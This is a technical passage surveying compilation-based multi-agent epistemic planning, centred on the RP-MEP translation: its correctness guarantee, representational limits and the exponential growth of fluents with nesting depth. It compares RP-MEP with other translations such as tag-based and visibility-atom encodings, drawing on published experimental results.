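The other rules only produce effects that are already in the list. For example, inverted closure applied to effect 2 deletes Bel(Ann, ¬p), which effect 4 already deletes. Uncertain firing adds nothing because the original effect has no condition. Cara also notices her own action, which gives another eight effects like those for Bob. The depth limit then stops the process, since "Cara believes that Bob believes that Ann believes p" has depth 3.

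Effect 10 deletes Bob's earlier belief that Ann does not believe p. In Grapevine, an agent notices one agent telling another something only if it is in the same room, so effects 5 to 12 occur only if Bob is in Room 1. If he has walked to Room 2, the first four effects still occur but these do not. Ann then believes p while Bob believes that she does not, so the planner has reached the goal of the running example without a possible-worlds model.

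Bob now believes that Ann believes p, but none of the twelve effects makes him believe p himself, because in a logic of belief Ann could be wrong. Grapevine's own telling action has one written effect for each listener. If all three agents are certain to be in one room, its three effects grow to 60 at depth 2, with 4 for each agent's belief about p and 8 for each of the six ordered pairs of different agents.

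### What the correctness theorem guarantees

Muise and colleagues prove that, for any consistent set of beliefs, a compiled action leads to exactly the beliefs that their definition of belief change prescribes. The translation is therefore sound and complete with respect to RP-MEP. Every plan for the translated problem solves the RP-MEP problem, and if the RP-MEP problem has a plan, so does the translated problem.

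The guarantee assumes a sound and complete planner and a problem description without contradictions. The rules do not check for contradictions. If a modeller wrote an action that makes Ann believe both p and ¬p, the planner would apply the action's deletions first and then add both fluents.

The theorem compares the translation with RP-MEP's own definition of planning over sets of literals, not with dynamic epistemic logic. The more ambitious 2015 version compared it with all KD45 possible-worlds models that fit the initial beliefs, but omitted a formal proof for lack of space. The later article defines the meaning of an action directly on sets of literals and proves the theorem for that definition. RP-MEP can therefore be complete in this sense and still miss a plan that works in a possible-worlds model of the same scenario.

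### Facts that everyone always knows

In Grapevine, everybody can see who is in which room. The basic encoding would nevertheless create fluents for "Bob believes that Ann believes that Cara is in Room 1" and update all of them whenever somebody changes rooms. Muise and colleagues let the modeller mark facts such as Cara's location as always known. Every agent then knows at all times whether the fact is true, and this is common knowledge.

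An always-known fact needs no fluents for nested belief, and changes to it need no ancillary effects. If its fluent is false, it is common knowledge that the fact is false, whereas a false fluent for an ordinary fact means only that the root agent doesn't believe it. An always-known fact can change during the plan, as when Bob walks to another room, but the effects that change it may depend only on other always-known facts. If Bob's position could depend on a secret, agents who did not know the secret would not know where he was.

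Always-known facts are the only form of common knowledge in RP-MEP. They include map layouts and positions that everyone can see, but an ordinary secret cannot become common knowledge during a plan. Treating facts as always known also makes the planner faster by removing redundant fluents and effects. Muise and colleagues do not separately prove that the translation stays correct with always-known facts, but argue that it does because the changes amount to careful bookkeeping.

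### One agent's viewpoint

The whole state describes the root agent's beliefs. An action is possible if the root agent believes its preconditions hold, and the goal counts as reached when the root agent believes it has been. A root agent with mistaken beliefs can therefore receive a plan that fails in practice. The planner also chooses every agent's actions, so it does not account for other agents acting on plans of their own.

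RP-MEP can represent lies because the root agent's beliefs can differ from those it attributes to others. One action may make the root agent believe a statement and also believe that Bob believes the opposite. In the problem files that Muise and colleagues publish, a speaker can share a secret or lie about it. Both actions require the speaker to believe the secret. Sharing makes listeners in the room believe it, and lying makes them believe its negation. In both cases a listener's belief changes only if he or she still considers the new belief possible, so nobody gives up a firm belief.

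One of their goals, carried over to the running example, is that Ann should believe p while Bob believes that Ann believes ¬p. Four actions achieve it:

1. Bob walks to Room 2.
2. Cara tells the truth in Room 1, and Ann comes to believe p.
3. Bob walks back to Room 1.
4. Cara lies, saying that p is false.

Ann ignores the lie because she no longer considers ¬p possible. Bob missed the first telling and thinks Ann is still undecided, so he concludes that she now believes ¬p. He comes to believe ¬p as well.

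The planner can also check whether another agent, such as Bob, would see a way to reach a goal. In the 2015 paper, it does this by projecting the problem onto Bob. It keeps only the literals of the form Bel(Bob, φ), removes the Bel(Bob, ...) from each and uses the results as the new initial state. It treats action effects similarly. Repeating the projection answers questions such as whether Sue believes that Bob believes that Sue has a plan. Each projection removes one level of nesting, so the depth limit also bounds the number of projections.

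In the later article, an action may have several possible outcomes, and the root agent observes which one occurred as soon as it has acted. For example, asking Bob whether he believes that the lights are on has one outcome for each answer. The plan can therefore be a policy that chooses the next action according to the state, instead of a fixed sequence. Muise and colleagues assume that if the agent repeats an action in the same situation, every outcome will eventually occur. They concede that this is unrealistic for questions, since Bob would presumably keep giving the same answer.

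### What RP-MEP cannot represent

In Grapevine, Ann initially believes that Cara knows whether p is true. The ban on "or" excludes this belief, because Ann believes neither that Cara knows p is true nor that Cara knows p is false. Muise and colleagues show the ban's effect with an envelope that contains the answer to a question. The proposition s means that the answer is yes, and s is true. Alice and Bob can each look inside the envelope, and each sees when the other looks. The goal is for Bob to believe that Alice believes s.

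If Bob looks first, RP-MEP accepts the plan. Bob believes s, and when he then sees Alice look, mutual awareness adds Bel(Bob, Bel(Alice, s)).

The plan should also work if Alice looks first. A possible-worlds model of the story has one world where s is true and one where it is false. After Alice looks, her arrows lead from each world only to itself, while Bob's still lead to both. When Bob looks, he rules out the world where s is false. Alice believes s in his only remaining world, so the goal holds.

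RP-MEP rejects this plan. When Alice looks, Bob does not yet believe s or ¬s, so the compiled action cannot add Bel(Bob, Bel(Alice, s)) or Bel(Bob, Bel(Alice, ¬s)). Through uncertain firing and mutual awareness, it records only that Bob considers it possible that Alice believes s and possible that she believes ¬s. Both would also hold if Bob thought Alice might have no opinion. Once Bob has looked, nothing in the state connects what he has learned with what Alice must have seen.

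The gap affects practical problems too. *‘Knowing Whether’ in Proper Epistemic Knowledge Bases* (Miller, Felli and colleagues, 2016) describes two unmanned vehicles searching for survivors. The second vehicle finds a survivor at a point that the first has already surveyed. It should infer that the first vehicle knows about the survivor and has gone back to report, so it should survey the remaining points and need not attempt a rescue. To infer this, it must have stored the belief that the first vehicle knows whether there is a survivor there. *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2018) also says that compilation-based planners cannot handle disjunctive belief. Its other two criticisms, that such planners produce only linear plans and allow only public actions, do not apply to the later version of RP-MEP.

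Muise and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that solving epistemic problems efficiently requires giving up some expressive power, and that restricted representations will be essential for planners to move beyond puzzles to large tasks. Classical planners typically do not support "or" between plain facts either, so RP-MEP only adds to what they can express. Allowing "or" inside beliefs would force the compiler to create fluents for the parts of compound formulas, and processing those formulas could take doubly exponential time and space. A modeller who needs "Bob knows whether s" can still introduce a special fluent for it, but must write by hand all the effects that keep it consistent with the other beliefs.

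The argument is strongest for problems where agents learn definite facts or are deceived about them, as in Grapevine. It is weaker where agents see others learn something without learning it themselves, which is common when people watch each other read, look or search. Miller and colleagues report that in their modelling work, the lack of disjunction caused trouble only in these cases, so they add a separate operator for "agent i knows whether". This keeps queries fast but gives complete answers to fewer of them. Muise and colleagues list this kind of limited disjunction as future work for RP-MEP.

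## Where exactly does the translated problem blow up?

Before the search begins, RP-MEP's compiler lists a fluent for every restricted modal literal up to the depth limit, along with the effects of each action on those fluents. Both lists grow exponentially with the depth limit. Their growth rates can be calculated from the encoding and compared with published measurements.

### Counting the facts

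Each step in a literal's chain of operators names one of n agents and uses either Bel or Pos, so there are 2n possible steps and (2n)ᵏ chains of length k. With m facts, each plain or negated, a chain can end in 2m ways. The number of literals up to depth d is therefore

2m × (1 + 2n + (2n)² + … + (2n)ᵈ).

With Ann, Bob and Cara, one secret and depth 2, this gives 2 × (1 + 6 + 36) = 86 fluents, or 258 for all three secrets. The same problem without nested belief needed nine fluents in total. At depth 5, a single secret needs 18,662 fluents.

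Muise and colleagues do not state this formula, but they report the number of fluents in each problem they compiled. In their Corridor problems, agents have beliefs about one secret. In Grapevine, every agent has a secret, so m = n. With a small constant added, the formula matches all the published counts.

| Problem | Agents | Depth | Formula | Constant | Sum | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
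| Corridor | 3 | 1 | 14 | 40 | 54 | 54 |
| Corridor | 3 | 5 | 18,662 | 40 | 18,702 | 18,702 |
| Corridor | 5 | 5 | 222,222 | 40 | 222,262 | 222,262 |
| Corridor | 7 | 5 | 1,158,390 | 40 | 1,158,430 | none (compiler ran out of memory) |
| Grapevine | 4 | 2 | 584 | 44 | 628 | 628 |
| Grapevine | 8 | 2 | 4,368 | 68 | 4,436 | 4,436 |

The constants come from the always-known facts, which need no nested versions. The published Grapevine files have three rooms. With eight agents, there are 34 such facts: 24 possible positions, 9 possible connections between rooms and one marker for a start-up action. The constant is twice that number, 68. If the compiler treated these facts like the secrets, the problem would have 22,932 fluents instead of 4,436.

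The formula includes literals that repeat an agent, such as Bel(Ann, Bel(Ann, p)). Muise and colleagues describe removing these repetitions, but their counts fit only if the repetitions are included. Without them, each level of nesting after the first has 2(n − 1) options instead of 2n. The Corridor problem with five agents and depth 5 would then have 93,622 belief fluents instead of 222,222, but each further level would still multiply the number by about eight.

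The number of fluents grows linearly with the number of facts and exponentially with depth. With the depth limit fixed, it grows with the number of agents as a polynomial of degree d, or d + 1 in Grapevine, where each new agent brings a new secret. Muise and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in both agents and depth, but the formula supports this only for depth. Polynomial growth can still be steep. In Grapevine at depth 2, going from four agents to eight multiplies the number of belief fluents by about 7.5.

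### Counting the effects

Each action in the translated problem also needs a list of the fluents it changes, and part of that list comes from closure. A literal with k Bel operators implies 2ᵏ − 1 weaker literals, because each Bel can independently be weakened to Pos. An action that adds a literal with five Bel operators must therefore also add the 31 literals it implies and delete the negations of all 32.

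The rule for mutual awareness then copies these effects for every observer, at each level of nesting up to the depth limit. If Cara tells p while everyone is in the room, the action sets every fluent about p that contains at least one operator, adding half of them and deleting the other half. The three-agent telling in the previous section has 60 effects because, without repetitions, there are 62 literals about p up to depth 2, and the telling leaves only p and ¬p unchanged. With five agents and depth 5, the same calculation gives 93,620 effects for one telling.

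Each version of an action needs its own list of effects. In Grapevine with eight agents, any agent can tell any of the eight secrets in any of the three rooms, truthfully or falsely, which makes 384 actions. At depth 2, each action has at least 480 effects, so the problem has at least 184,320 effects for 4,436 fluents, and the rule for uncertain firing adds more. With four agents, the same calculation gives 10,752 effects.

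This helps to explain why compile time grows faster than the number of fluents. Going from four to eight agents at depth 2 multiplies the number of fluents by 7, the number of these effects by 17, and the compile time that Muise and colleagues measured by about 19.

A planner may check conditions millions of times, so the compiler writes out these lists to make each check a simple lookup. Muise and colleagues prove that a program could also query and update a consistent set of literals in polynomial time without the lists.

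### What the experiments measured

A large translated problem can take the compiler longer to write out, use more of the planner's memory, and slow the search for a plan. Muise and colleagues tested their planner on three families of problems, and the relative size of these effects differs between them.

In the Corridor domain, agents walk along a row of rooms and announce the secret or its negation. Everyone in the same room or a neighbouring one hears the announcement and believes it. The goals require some agents to have correct beliefs and others incorrect ones. Muise and colleagues varied only the number of agents and the depth limit, and every plan they found had eight steps.

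| Agents | Depth | Fluents | Time to compile (s) | Time to solve (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 70 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 3 | 2,262 | 4.64 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 3 | 5,950 | 15.65 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 55.69 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | 1,776.10 | out of memory |
| 7 | 5 | – | out of memory | – |

Going from depth 3 to depth 5 with five agents increased the compile time from under five seconds to almost half an hour. That is a factor of about 380, or roughly 20 per level, so a computer 20 times as fast would allow about one more level.

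In a separate run of the same compiler, the search did not get harder as the problems grew. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2019), in *What you get is what you see*, compared the compiler with their own planner on a machine with one processor and 10 gigabytes of memory. The classical planner generated 21 search nodes on each of the eight Corridor problems, which ranged from 54 to 18,702 fluents. Compile time rose from 0.15 to 25.7 seconds, and the remaining time, which includes reading the translated problem, rose from 0.03 to 3.9 seconds. Their fluent counts also fit the formula, including those for sizes that Muise and colleagues did not test, such as 3,810 fluents for six agents at depth 3.

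Muise and colleagues do not say what filled the planner's memory at five agents and depth 5. It was probably not the states, because a state with 222,262 true-or-false facts takes only about 28 kilobytes. Thousands of them would fit in an ordinary computer's memory, and the smaller problems needed only 21 states. The lists of effects, with tens of thousands of entries per announcement, are a more likely cause.

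The Grapevine problems extend the running example to four or eight agents and three rooms. Their goals combine two, four or eight conditions about what the agents believe.

| Agents | Depth | Goal conditions | Fluents | Plan length | Time to compile (s) | Time to solve (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 116 | 12 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 628 | 27 | 13.02 | 2.35 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 340 | 16 | 5.52 | 0.83 |
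| 8 | 2 | 2 | 4,436 | 5 | 253.69 | 309.79 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 4,436 | 9 | 260.27 | 303.81 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4,436 | 17 | 254.20 | 337.48 |

With eight agents and depth 2, solving took longer than compiling. Finding a 5-step plan took about as long as finding a 17-step one, so the planner probably spent most of the time preparing and handling the large problem rather than exploring alternatives.

Hu and colleagues also report the number of search nodes for a two-room version of Grapevine. With eight agents and eight goal conditions, the planner generated 2,002 nodes at depth 1 and 4,371 at depth 2. Excluding compilation, the runs took 1.2 and 173 seconds, or about 0.6 and 40 milliseconds per node. The number of nodes roughly doubled, while the time per node rose more than 60-fold. The larger translation therefore slows the search even when the search explores few additional states. At depth 3, for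 which the formula predicts about 70,000 fluents, the run exceeded its 10 gigabytes of memory.

The choice of classical planner also matters. Hu and colleagues first tried to solve the translated problems with the planner they used for their own method, which guides its search by checking whether a state contains combinations of facts it has not seen before. That check takes more computation as the number of facts grows, and it made planning impractical, so they used the default planner from Muise and colleagues' system for the comparison.

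**Selective Communication.** In these problems, which are closer to an application, three or four agents search rooms for survivors of a disaster, tell each other what they find and bring the survivors to a medical area. There are five scenarios with four problems each. One scenario only requires some agent to have a belief about where each survivor is. In another, every agent must believe that all the others have this belief. The other three differ in who has to be informed, whether agents broadcast or speak to one agent at a time, and whether obstacles block their way.

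The translated problems have between 594 and 1,728 fluents. Compiling them took between 0.6 and 26 seconds, and the plans had up to 73 steps. The planner found 18 of the 20 plans in 0.6 seconds or less. A problem that needs a long plan can therefore be easy to solve after translation, as long as the number of agents and the depth are small.

In the two exceptions, solving took longer than compiling. Both require all agents to believe that the others believe the survivors' locations. One has 1,032 fluents and took 18.3 seconds to solve, while a problem with the same number of fluents and the simpler goal took 0.09 seconds. The difficulty evidently came from finding a longer plan, with 42 steps instead of 20, and not from the translation's size.

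Compile times did not closely follow the number of fluents either. The largest problem, with 1,728 fluents, took 8.6 seconds, while problems with 1,264 fluents took about 25 seconds when agents could speak to only one other agent at a time. This restriction requires a separate action for each pair of speaker and listener, and the compiler has to compute the effects of each.

Better classical planners speed up only the search, not the compilation that comes before it. Muise and colleagues ran each problem with an older and a newer planner. In Grapevine with four agents, depth 2 and eight goal conditions, the older planner took 216 seconds and the newer one 2.35. On the 1,032-fluent problem with the harder goal, the time fell from 1,608 seconds to 18. In Corridor, where the search was already easy, the newer planner made almost no difference.

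### Is a depth of 1 or 2 enough?

Critics of the translation approach usually point to growth with formula depth. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) claims that planners that translate the problem and planners that store possible-worlds models both face exponential growth in the depth of the formulas. This is accurate for RP-MEP but less accurate for possible-worlds models, which grow mainly because of private actions.

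Muise and colleagues acknowledge the growth. They call compilation the bottleneck of their approach and present the Corridor problems at depth 5 as a test of its limits, but argue that most interesting uses need only depth 1 or 2. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (2023), Klassen, Muise and McIlraith use the same compiler to plan with preferences about what agents believe, for example that Bob should know where an object is but Alice should not. They concede that the translation does not scale well with depth, but argue that many interesting preferences have low depth.

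All the experiments used depth 1, with three to eight agents besides the root agent, and compiling never took more than 5.5 seconds. The classical planner often took 30 to 60 seconds, but these times are a poor measure of the problems' difficulty because the planner could spend up to 30 seconds searching for better plans, and its total time could exceed that.

The depth limit is also less strict than it looks, because it does not count the root agent's own belief. If the root agent is one of the characters, say Cara, a limit of 2 covers "Cara believes that Bob believes that Ann believes p", which has depth 3 when written in full. *EnactToM*, which comes from outside this group, also supports a low limit. It caps its tasks at depth 3 because reasoning beyond that is difficult even for humans.

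The evidence for the defence still comes mostly from the experience of people who built or used the planner, and its limit to shallow nesting also influences which problems they choose. Lakemeyer and Lespérance pointed out that some forms of deception depend on deeper nesting.

The defence also leaves out the number of agents. At depth 2, Grapevine with eight agents took more than nine minutes in total. With 20 agents, the formula gives 65,640 belief fluents, nearly as many as in the problem that exhausted memory in Hu and colleagues' test. But with three agents and one secret, the planner solved a problem at depth 5 in about a minute. It can therefore handle deeper nesting than assumed in the defence when the group is small, but may have trouble even at depth 2 when the group is large.

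These times date from 2021 or earlier and depend on the machine. The same Corridor problem with 18,702 fluents took 55.7 seconds to compile in Muise and colleagues' test and 25.7 seconds in Hu and colleagues' earlier one. The number of fluents, and how it grows, is the same on any machine.

### Generating only what the goal needs

Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky point out in the 2022 journal version of their paper that the compiler generates every possible belief up to a depth fixed in advance. Many of these beliefs are irrelevant to the goal. Muise and colleagues propose generating only the fluents and conditional effects relevant to the goal, but leave this to future work in their 2021 article.

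The deception goal from the previous section, that Ann should believe p while Bob believes that Ann believes ¬p, shows how much this could save. The published Grapevine problem with this goal has four agents and depth 2. Both goal conditions concern the same secret, and no action links beliefs about one secret to beliefs about another, so dropping the other three secrets would reduce the belief fluents from 584 to 146 without changing the set of useful plans. The number of fluents would still grow just as fast with depth unless the compiler also dropped nested beliefs that the goal does not need, such as those about what the fourth agent believes.

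Some evidence suggests that such pruning speeds up planning. EFP 2.0, a planner that searches over possible-worlds models, took 2,698 seconds on one Grapevine problem, but 100 seconds after the experimenters removed irrelevant facts by hand.

*EnactToM* already builds its translation from the goal. Its bowl task needed only two knowledge facts, whereas the full list for two agents, one fact and depth 2 would have 42 literals. However, *EnactToM* records only what agents have observed or been told. RP-MEP also has to handle lies and withdrawn beliefs, so a pruned version of RP-MEP would need to keep every literal that could affect a relevant condition, including the negations that an action must delete.

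Pruning has the drawback of tying the translation to one goal. In the present version, which isn't pruned, the goal can change without altering the rest of the translated problem. Klassen and colleagues used this to compile each problem once and then add four different kinds of preferences to the result. A system that answers many questions about the same situation can reuse a translation that took several minutes to compile, whereas one pruned for a single goal may have to be redone for the next.

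## Do other translations avoid the blow-up?

RP-MEP grows exponentially with nesting depth because it creates a fluent for every possible nested belief. Other translations store different information, for example what would follow from each assumption about the initial state, or who can see which facts. Most of them still grow exponentially, but often with a different quantity, so a problem that is too large for one translation can be small for another.

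### Storing assumptions about the start

The idea of treating knowledge as a plain fact comes from single-agent planning. An early example is PKS, a planner that Ron Petrick and Fahiem Bacchus presented in 2002. It keeps lists of what the agent knows and what the agent will find out while acting, and updates them directly instead of enumerating possible worlds. Researchers call this planning "at the knowledge level".

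Palacios and Geffner (2014), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, translate such problems into classical planning. In conformant planning, the agent doesn't know the initial state and cannot react to observations, so it needs one sequence of actions that works from every possible initial state. Their basic translation, K₀, replaces each fluent p with two, Kp for "p is known to be true" and K¬p for "p is known to be false". An effect C → p then becomes two effects:

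- If C is known to be true, add Kp.
- Unless C is known to be false, delete K¬p.

RP-MEP's rule for uncertain firing applies the second of these to nested beliefs. K₀ only doubles the number of fluents, but it misses some plans. Suppose Bolander's father, whose parcel is at one of two post offices, needs a plan that does not depend on what he notices along the way. Visiting an office gives him the parcel if it is there. Visiting office 1 deletes K(does not have parcel) but does not add K(has parcel), because he does not know that the parcel is there. The same happens at office 2. After both visits he certainly has the parcel, but K₀ has still not added K(has parcel), so it misses this plan.

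The general translation adds tags, which are assumptions about the initial state. The fluent KL/t means "if t was true at the start, L is true now". The father needs two tags, "office 1" and "office 2". If he has the parcel under both tags, and one of them must be true, a merge action establishes that he has the parcel.

| After | Has parcel, if it was at office 1 | Has parcel, if it was at office 2 | Has parcel for certain |
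|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | no | no |
| Visit to office 1 | yes | no | no |
| Visit to office 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Merge | yes | yes | yes |

Removing the merge leaves the plan, which is to visit both offices.

The number of fluents is proportional to the number of tags. With one tag for each possible initial state, the translation captures every conformant plan, but n independent unknown facts need 2ⁿ tags. In Palacios and Geffner's tests, this version solved many problems with about 1,000 initial states, but ran out of memory on some with 2,000 and on both problems with a million. It did well when there were few initial states, as in a family of problems where an agent has to reach the centre of a square grid without knowing which of the four corners it starts in. The translation solved a 116 × 116 grid in under ten minutes, with a plan of 3,652 steps. Two planners that searched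 over sets of possible states failed to solve a 28 × 28 grid in two hours.

A translation often needs fewer tags than there are initial states. If ten parcels are each at one of two offices, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 initial states. But whether the father gets the third parcel depends only on where that parcel is, so two tags per parcel, 20 in all, cover every case. Palacios and Geffner define the conformant width of a goal or precondition as the smallest number of initial statements, such as "office 1 or office 2", that have to be considered together to settle all the uncertainty relevant to it. The width of a problem is the largest width among its goals and preconditions, which is 1 for the ten parcels.

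Their translation Kᵢ uses tags of at most i facts. Its size is exponential in i but polynomial in everything else, and it misses no plans if the problem's width is at most i. Ten of the 15 benchmark families they examined have width 1. T₀, the planner they built on these translations, performed best in the conformant track of the 2006 planning competition.

The width can also grow with the size of the problem. If a robot has to collect m objects whose locations are unknown and can hold only one at a time, the width is m, because the location of each object affects whether the robot's hand is empty when it reaches for another.

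How a modeller describes a problem matters too. One benchmark asks for a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that sorts any n entries. K₁ cannot solve the usual description of this problem, so Palacios and Geffner tried describing the entries with facts that compare two of them at a time. With this description, even K₀ was enough for a classical planner to solve problems with up to 20 entries, while the two planners that search over sets of states could not get beyond three.

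All of these fluents describe the knowledge of one agent. They cannot express that Bob knows something about what Ann knows.

### Storing which initial states each agent can tell apart

In *Beliefs in Multiagent Planning*, Kominis and Geffner (2015) extend the tags to several agents, using one tag for each possible initial state. They use two kinds of fluents. L/s means "L is true now if s was the initial state", and Dᵢ(s, s′) means "agent i can tell initial states s and s′ apart". When agent i senses whether a formula is true, the action adds Dᵢ(s, s′) for every pair of initial states that give the formula different truth values. The formula can be about knowledge, for example "Bob knows p".

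This translation derives knowledge with a rule instead of storing it as fluents in the state. Agent i knows L in s if L is true in s and, for every other initial state s′, either L is also true in s′ or agent i can tell s and s′ apart. Applying the rule to its own results gives knowledge about knowledge. The classical planner applies the rule in each state it visits, so it computes some of the agents' beliefs during the search, as planners based on perspective functions do.

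This encoding accepts the plan that RP-MEP rejects in the envelope story, where Alice looks at the answer before Bob does. There are two initial states, *yes* and *no*. When Alice looks, the encoding adds a fluent meaning that she can tell them apart. The rule then derives that she knows the answer in both states, and therefore that Bob knows she knows it. When Bob looks, the encoding adds the corresponding fluent for him, and in *yes* he then knows that Alice knows the answer is yes. Kominis and Geffner's plans must work from every initial state, so the modeller would write the goal as "if the answer is yes, Bob knows that Alice knows it".

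Kominis and Geffner prove that an action sequence solves the translated problem exactly when it solves the original. The translation needs derived facts only for the beliefs that the problem mentions, and a belief nested five deep needs only five per initial state. Nesting depth therefore adds little to the translation's size, but the size grows quadratically with the number of initial states, because each agent needs a fluent for every pair of them.

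With five agents and one unknown fact, Kominis and Geffner's encoding has two initial states and stores 24 fluents at any depth, compared with 222,222 for RP-MEP at depth 5. But each additional independent unknown fact doubles the number of initial states and roughly quadruples the number of stored fluents, whereas RP-MEP's fluent count grows only in proportion to the number of facts. With ten unknown facts, Kominis and Geffner's encoding needs about 5.3 million fluents, and RP-MEP needs about 2.2 million at depth 5.

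Kominis and Geffner's experiments show the same growth. In the muddy children puzzle, each child can see whether the others are muddy but can't see their own state. After the father announces that at least one child is muddy, the children work out their own state by learning which of the others know theirs. In the active version, one child asks the others, one at a time, whether they know. In the block problem, two agents look for blocks in a corridor of rooms and tell each other what they find. The times below are for the classical planner Fast Downward with one of the heuristics they tested.

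| Problem | Initial states | Atoms in translation | Plan length | Total time (s) | Of which search (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy children, 3 | 8 | 212 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Muddy children, 5 | 32 | 3,312 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Muddy children, 7 | 128 | 61,504 | 14 | 55.1 | 9 |
| Active muddy child, 7 | 128 | 59,968 | 12 | 551 | 1.5 |
| Blocks, 2 | 9 | 348 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Blocks, 3 | 27 | 1,761 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
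| Blocks, 4 | 81 | 10,374 | 6 | 20.3 | 5.3 |

In the block problem, only two blocks matter for the goal. Each extra block triples the number of initial states without changing the length of the plan, yet two extra blocks made the planner more than 300 times slower. Kominis and Geffner list as future work a multi-agent version of width, which could avoid this. In the active muddy child problem, the search took 1.5 of the 551 seconds. Preparing the translated problem took almost all the rest, as it did for RP-MEP in the Corridor problems.

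The translation requires physical actions to be deterministic and all agents to start with the same set of possible initial states. Every action must also be public, although what an agent learns from it can be private. In one of Kominis and Geffner's examples, an agent finds out whether q is true and walks out of a second agent's earshot before telling a third. The second agent does not learn whether q is true but knows that the third has found out. The Grapevine goal, in which Bob wrongly believes that Ann does not believe p, therefore cannot be achieved. All the actions are separable, as defined earlier, so the number of worlds never grows.

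Kominis and Geffner (2017), in *Multiagent Online Planning with Nested Beliefs and Dialogue*, no longer require a plan to work from every initial state. One agent guesses the true initial state, and a classical planner finds a plan that works if the guess is right. The agents carry out the plan until they reach the goal or an observation contradicts the guess. If the guess is contradicted, the planning agent rules out that state, and it or another agent plans again. If the agents can never reach a dead end, the number of calls to the classical planner is at most the number of initial states times the square of the number of agents. For five muddy children this limit is 31 × 25 = 775.

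Plans can become shorter this way. The active muddy child, for example, only has to question the children it can see are muddy, instead of all of them. The plans also contain dialogue. In a plan for Ann, a step in which she learns whether Bob knows something represents her asking him, and a step in which Bob learns whether she knows it represents her volunteering information. But the translation is no smaller, because it still contains every initial state and every pair.

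### Storing who can see what

Cooper, Herzig and colleagues (2016), in *A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, build their states from visibility atoms. The atom S(Ann, p) means "Ann sees whether p is true", and S(Bob, S(Ann, p)) means "Bob sees whether Ann sees whether p is true". What an agent knows follows from what it sees:

- Know(Ann, p) is equivalent to p and S(Ann, p).
- Know(Bob, Know(Ann, p)) is equivalent to p, S(Ann, p), S(Bob, p) and S(Bob, S(Ann, p)).

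Each extra level of knowledge can double the number of atoms in such a list, so a goal nested five deep may need 32 atoms. But any formula about knowledge reduces to a combination of atoms, which a classical planner can handle directly.

In the envelope story, Alice's look adds S(Alice, s) and, because Bob sees her look, S(Bob, S(Alice, s)). Bob's look adds S(Bob, s). Together with s, these are the four atoms in the goal, so the plan works whoever looks first.

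An atom of depth k is a chain of k agents followed by a fact. With n agents, there are at most 1 + n + n² + … + nᵈ atoms per fact up to depth d. Five agents and depth 5 give 3,906 atoms, compared with 222,222 literals in RP-MEP. There are fewer atoms because each step in a chain names only an agent, while each step in an RP-MEP literal also specifies "believes" or "considers possible", and because ¬p has no separate atom. The number still grows exponentially with depth, by a factor of about five per level in this example.

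The encoding also needs fewer rules. Ann always sees whether she sees p, so Cooper and colleagues remove atoms that repeat an agent in this way. The remaining atoms are logically independent, so the compiler doesn't need RP-MEP's closure effects to keep them consistent. However, the modeller has to write out, for every depth, which atoms each action changes.

Cooper and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning. One of their tests is the gossip problem, in which agents phone each other in pairs and exchange all the secrets they know. The goal can be for everyone to know all the secrets, for everyone to know that everyone knows them, and so on. For five agents and the second goal, a classical planner confirmed that the minimum is nine calls.

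The drawback is that knowing "p or q" amounts to knowing p or knowing q. If Ann sees neither p nor q, she cannot rule out a world in which both are false, so she cannot know that at least one is true. The encoding therefore cannot express that the father knows his parcel is at one of two offices, or that the children know at least one of them is muddy. It can express one important kind of "or", that someone knows either that p is true or that p is false. A later journal article, *A Lightweight Epistemic Logic and its Application to Planning* (2021), gives the example "I don't know whether p, but I know that you know whether p", which RP-MEP's literals cannot express.

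Visibility atoms also exclude false belief. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a student who wants to read an exam in a teacher's office without the teacher knowing. If the teacher sees the student read the exam, leaving the office would end her view of the room and also delete her knowledge of what the student did. They avoid this by forbidding her to leave in that case, which they acknowledge is counter-intuitive.

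*Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* adds false belief by using two kinds of atoms, whose combinations cover every case. One means "Sally has a true belief about p", and the other means "Sally has a mere belief about p", a belief that is not knowledge.

| True belief about p | Mere belief about p | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | Sally observes p and knows whether it is true |
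| yes | yes | Sally's belief is right by luck |
| no | yes | Sally's belief is false |
| no | no | Sally has no belief about p |

Let p mean that Sally's marble is in the basket. While she is in the room, she observes p. When she leaves, she stops observing p and has only a belief, which is still true. Anne then moves the marble to a box. This deletes one atom, p, and leaves Sally's belief unchanged, so her belief is now false. An agent that starts observing a fact again learns its true value, which corrects any false belief about it.

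Planning with these atoms is as hard as classical planning, but their number grows faster than that of visibility atoms. Each step in a chain again has two options per agent, so the number of atoms per fact is exactly half of RP-MEP's count without repeated agents. Five agents would need 46,811 atoms per fact at depth 5. The approach limits actions and beliefs to depth 2, where five agents need 91.

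It also assumes that agents acquire beliefs only by observing, so Cara cannot make Bob believe ¬p by lying to him. A belief can still become false when something changes unnoticed. The atoms also cannot express that Ann knows Bob does not observe p but does not know what he believes about it.

### Storing only the beliefs in the goal

The compiler in *EnactToM* builds its translation from the goal. In the bowl task, agent 0 must know that agent 1 knows where the bowl is. The compiler creates the two knowledge facts that this goal needs and a third, that agent 0 knows where the bowl is. It then adds an observing action, which lets agent 1 learn the bowl's location once the bowl is on the table, and informing actions, which pass knowledge on to agent 0. Each informing action uses up one of two message tokens, since agent 1 may send only two messages.

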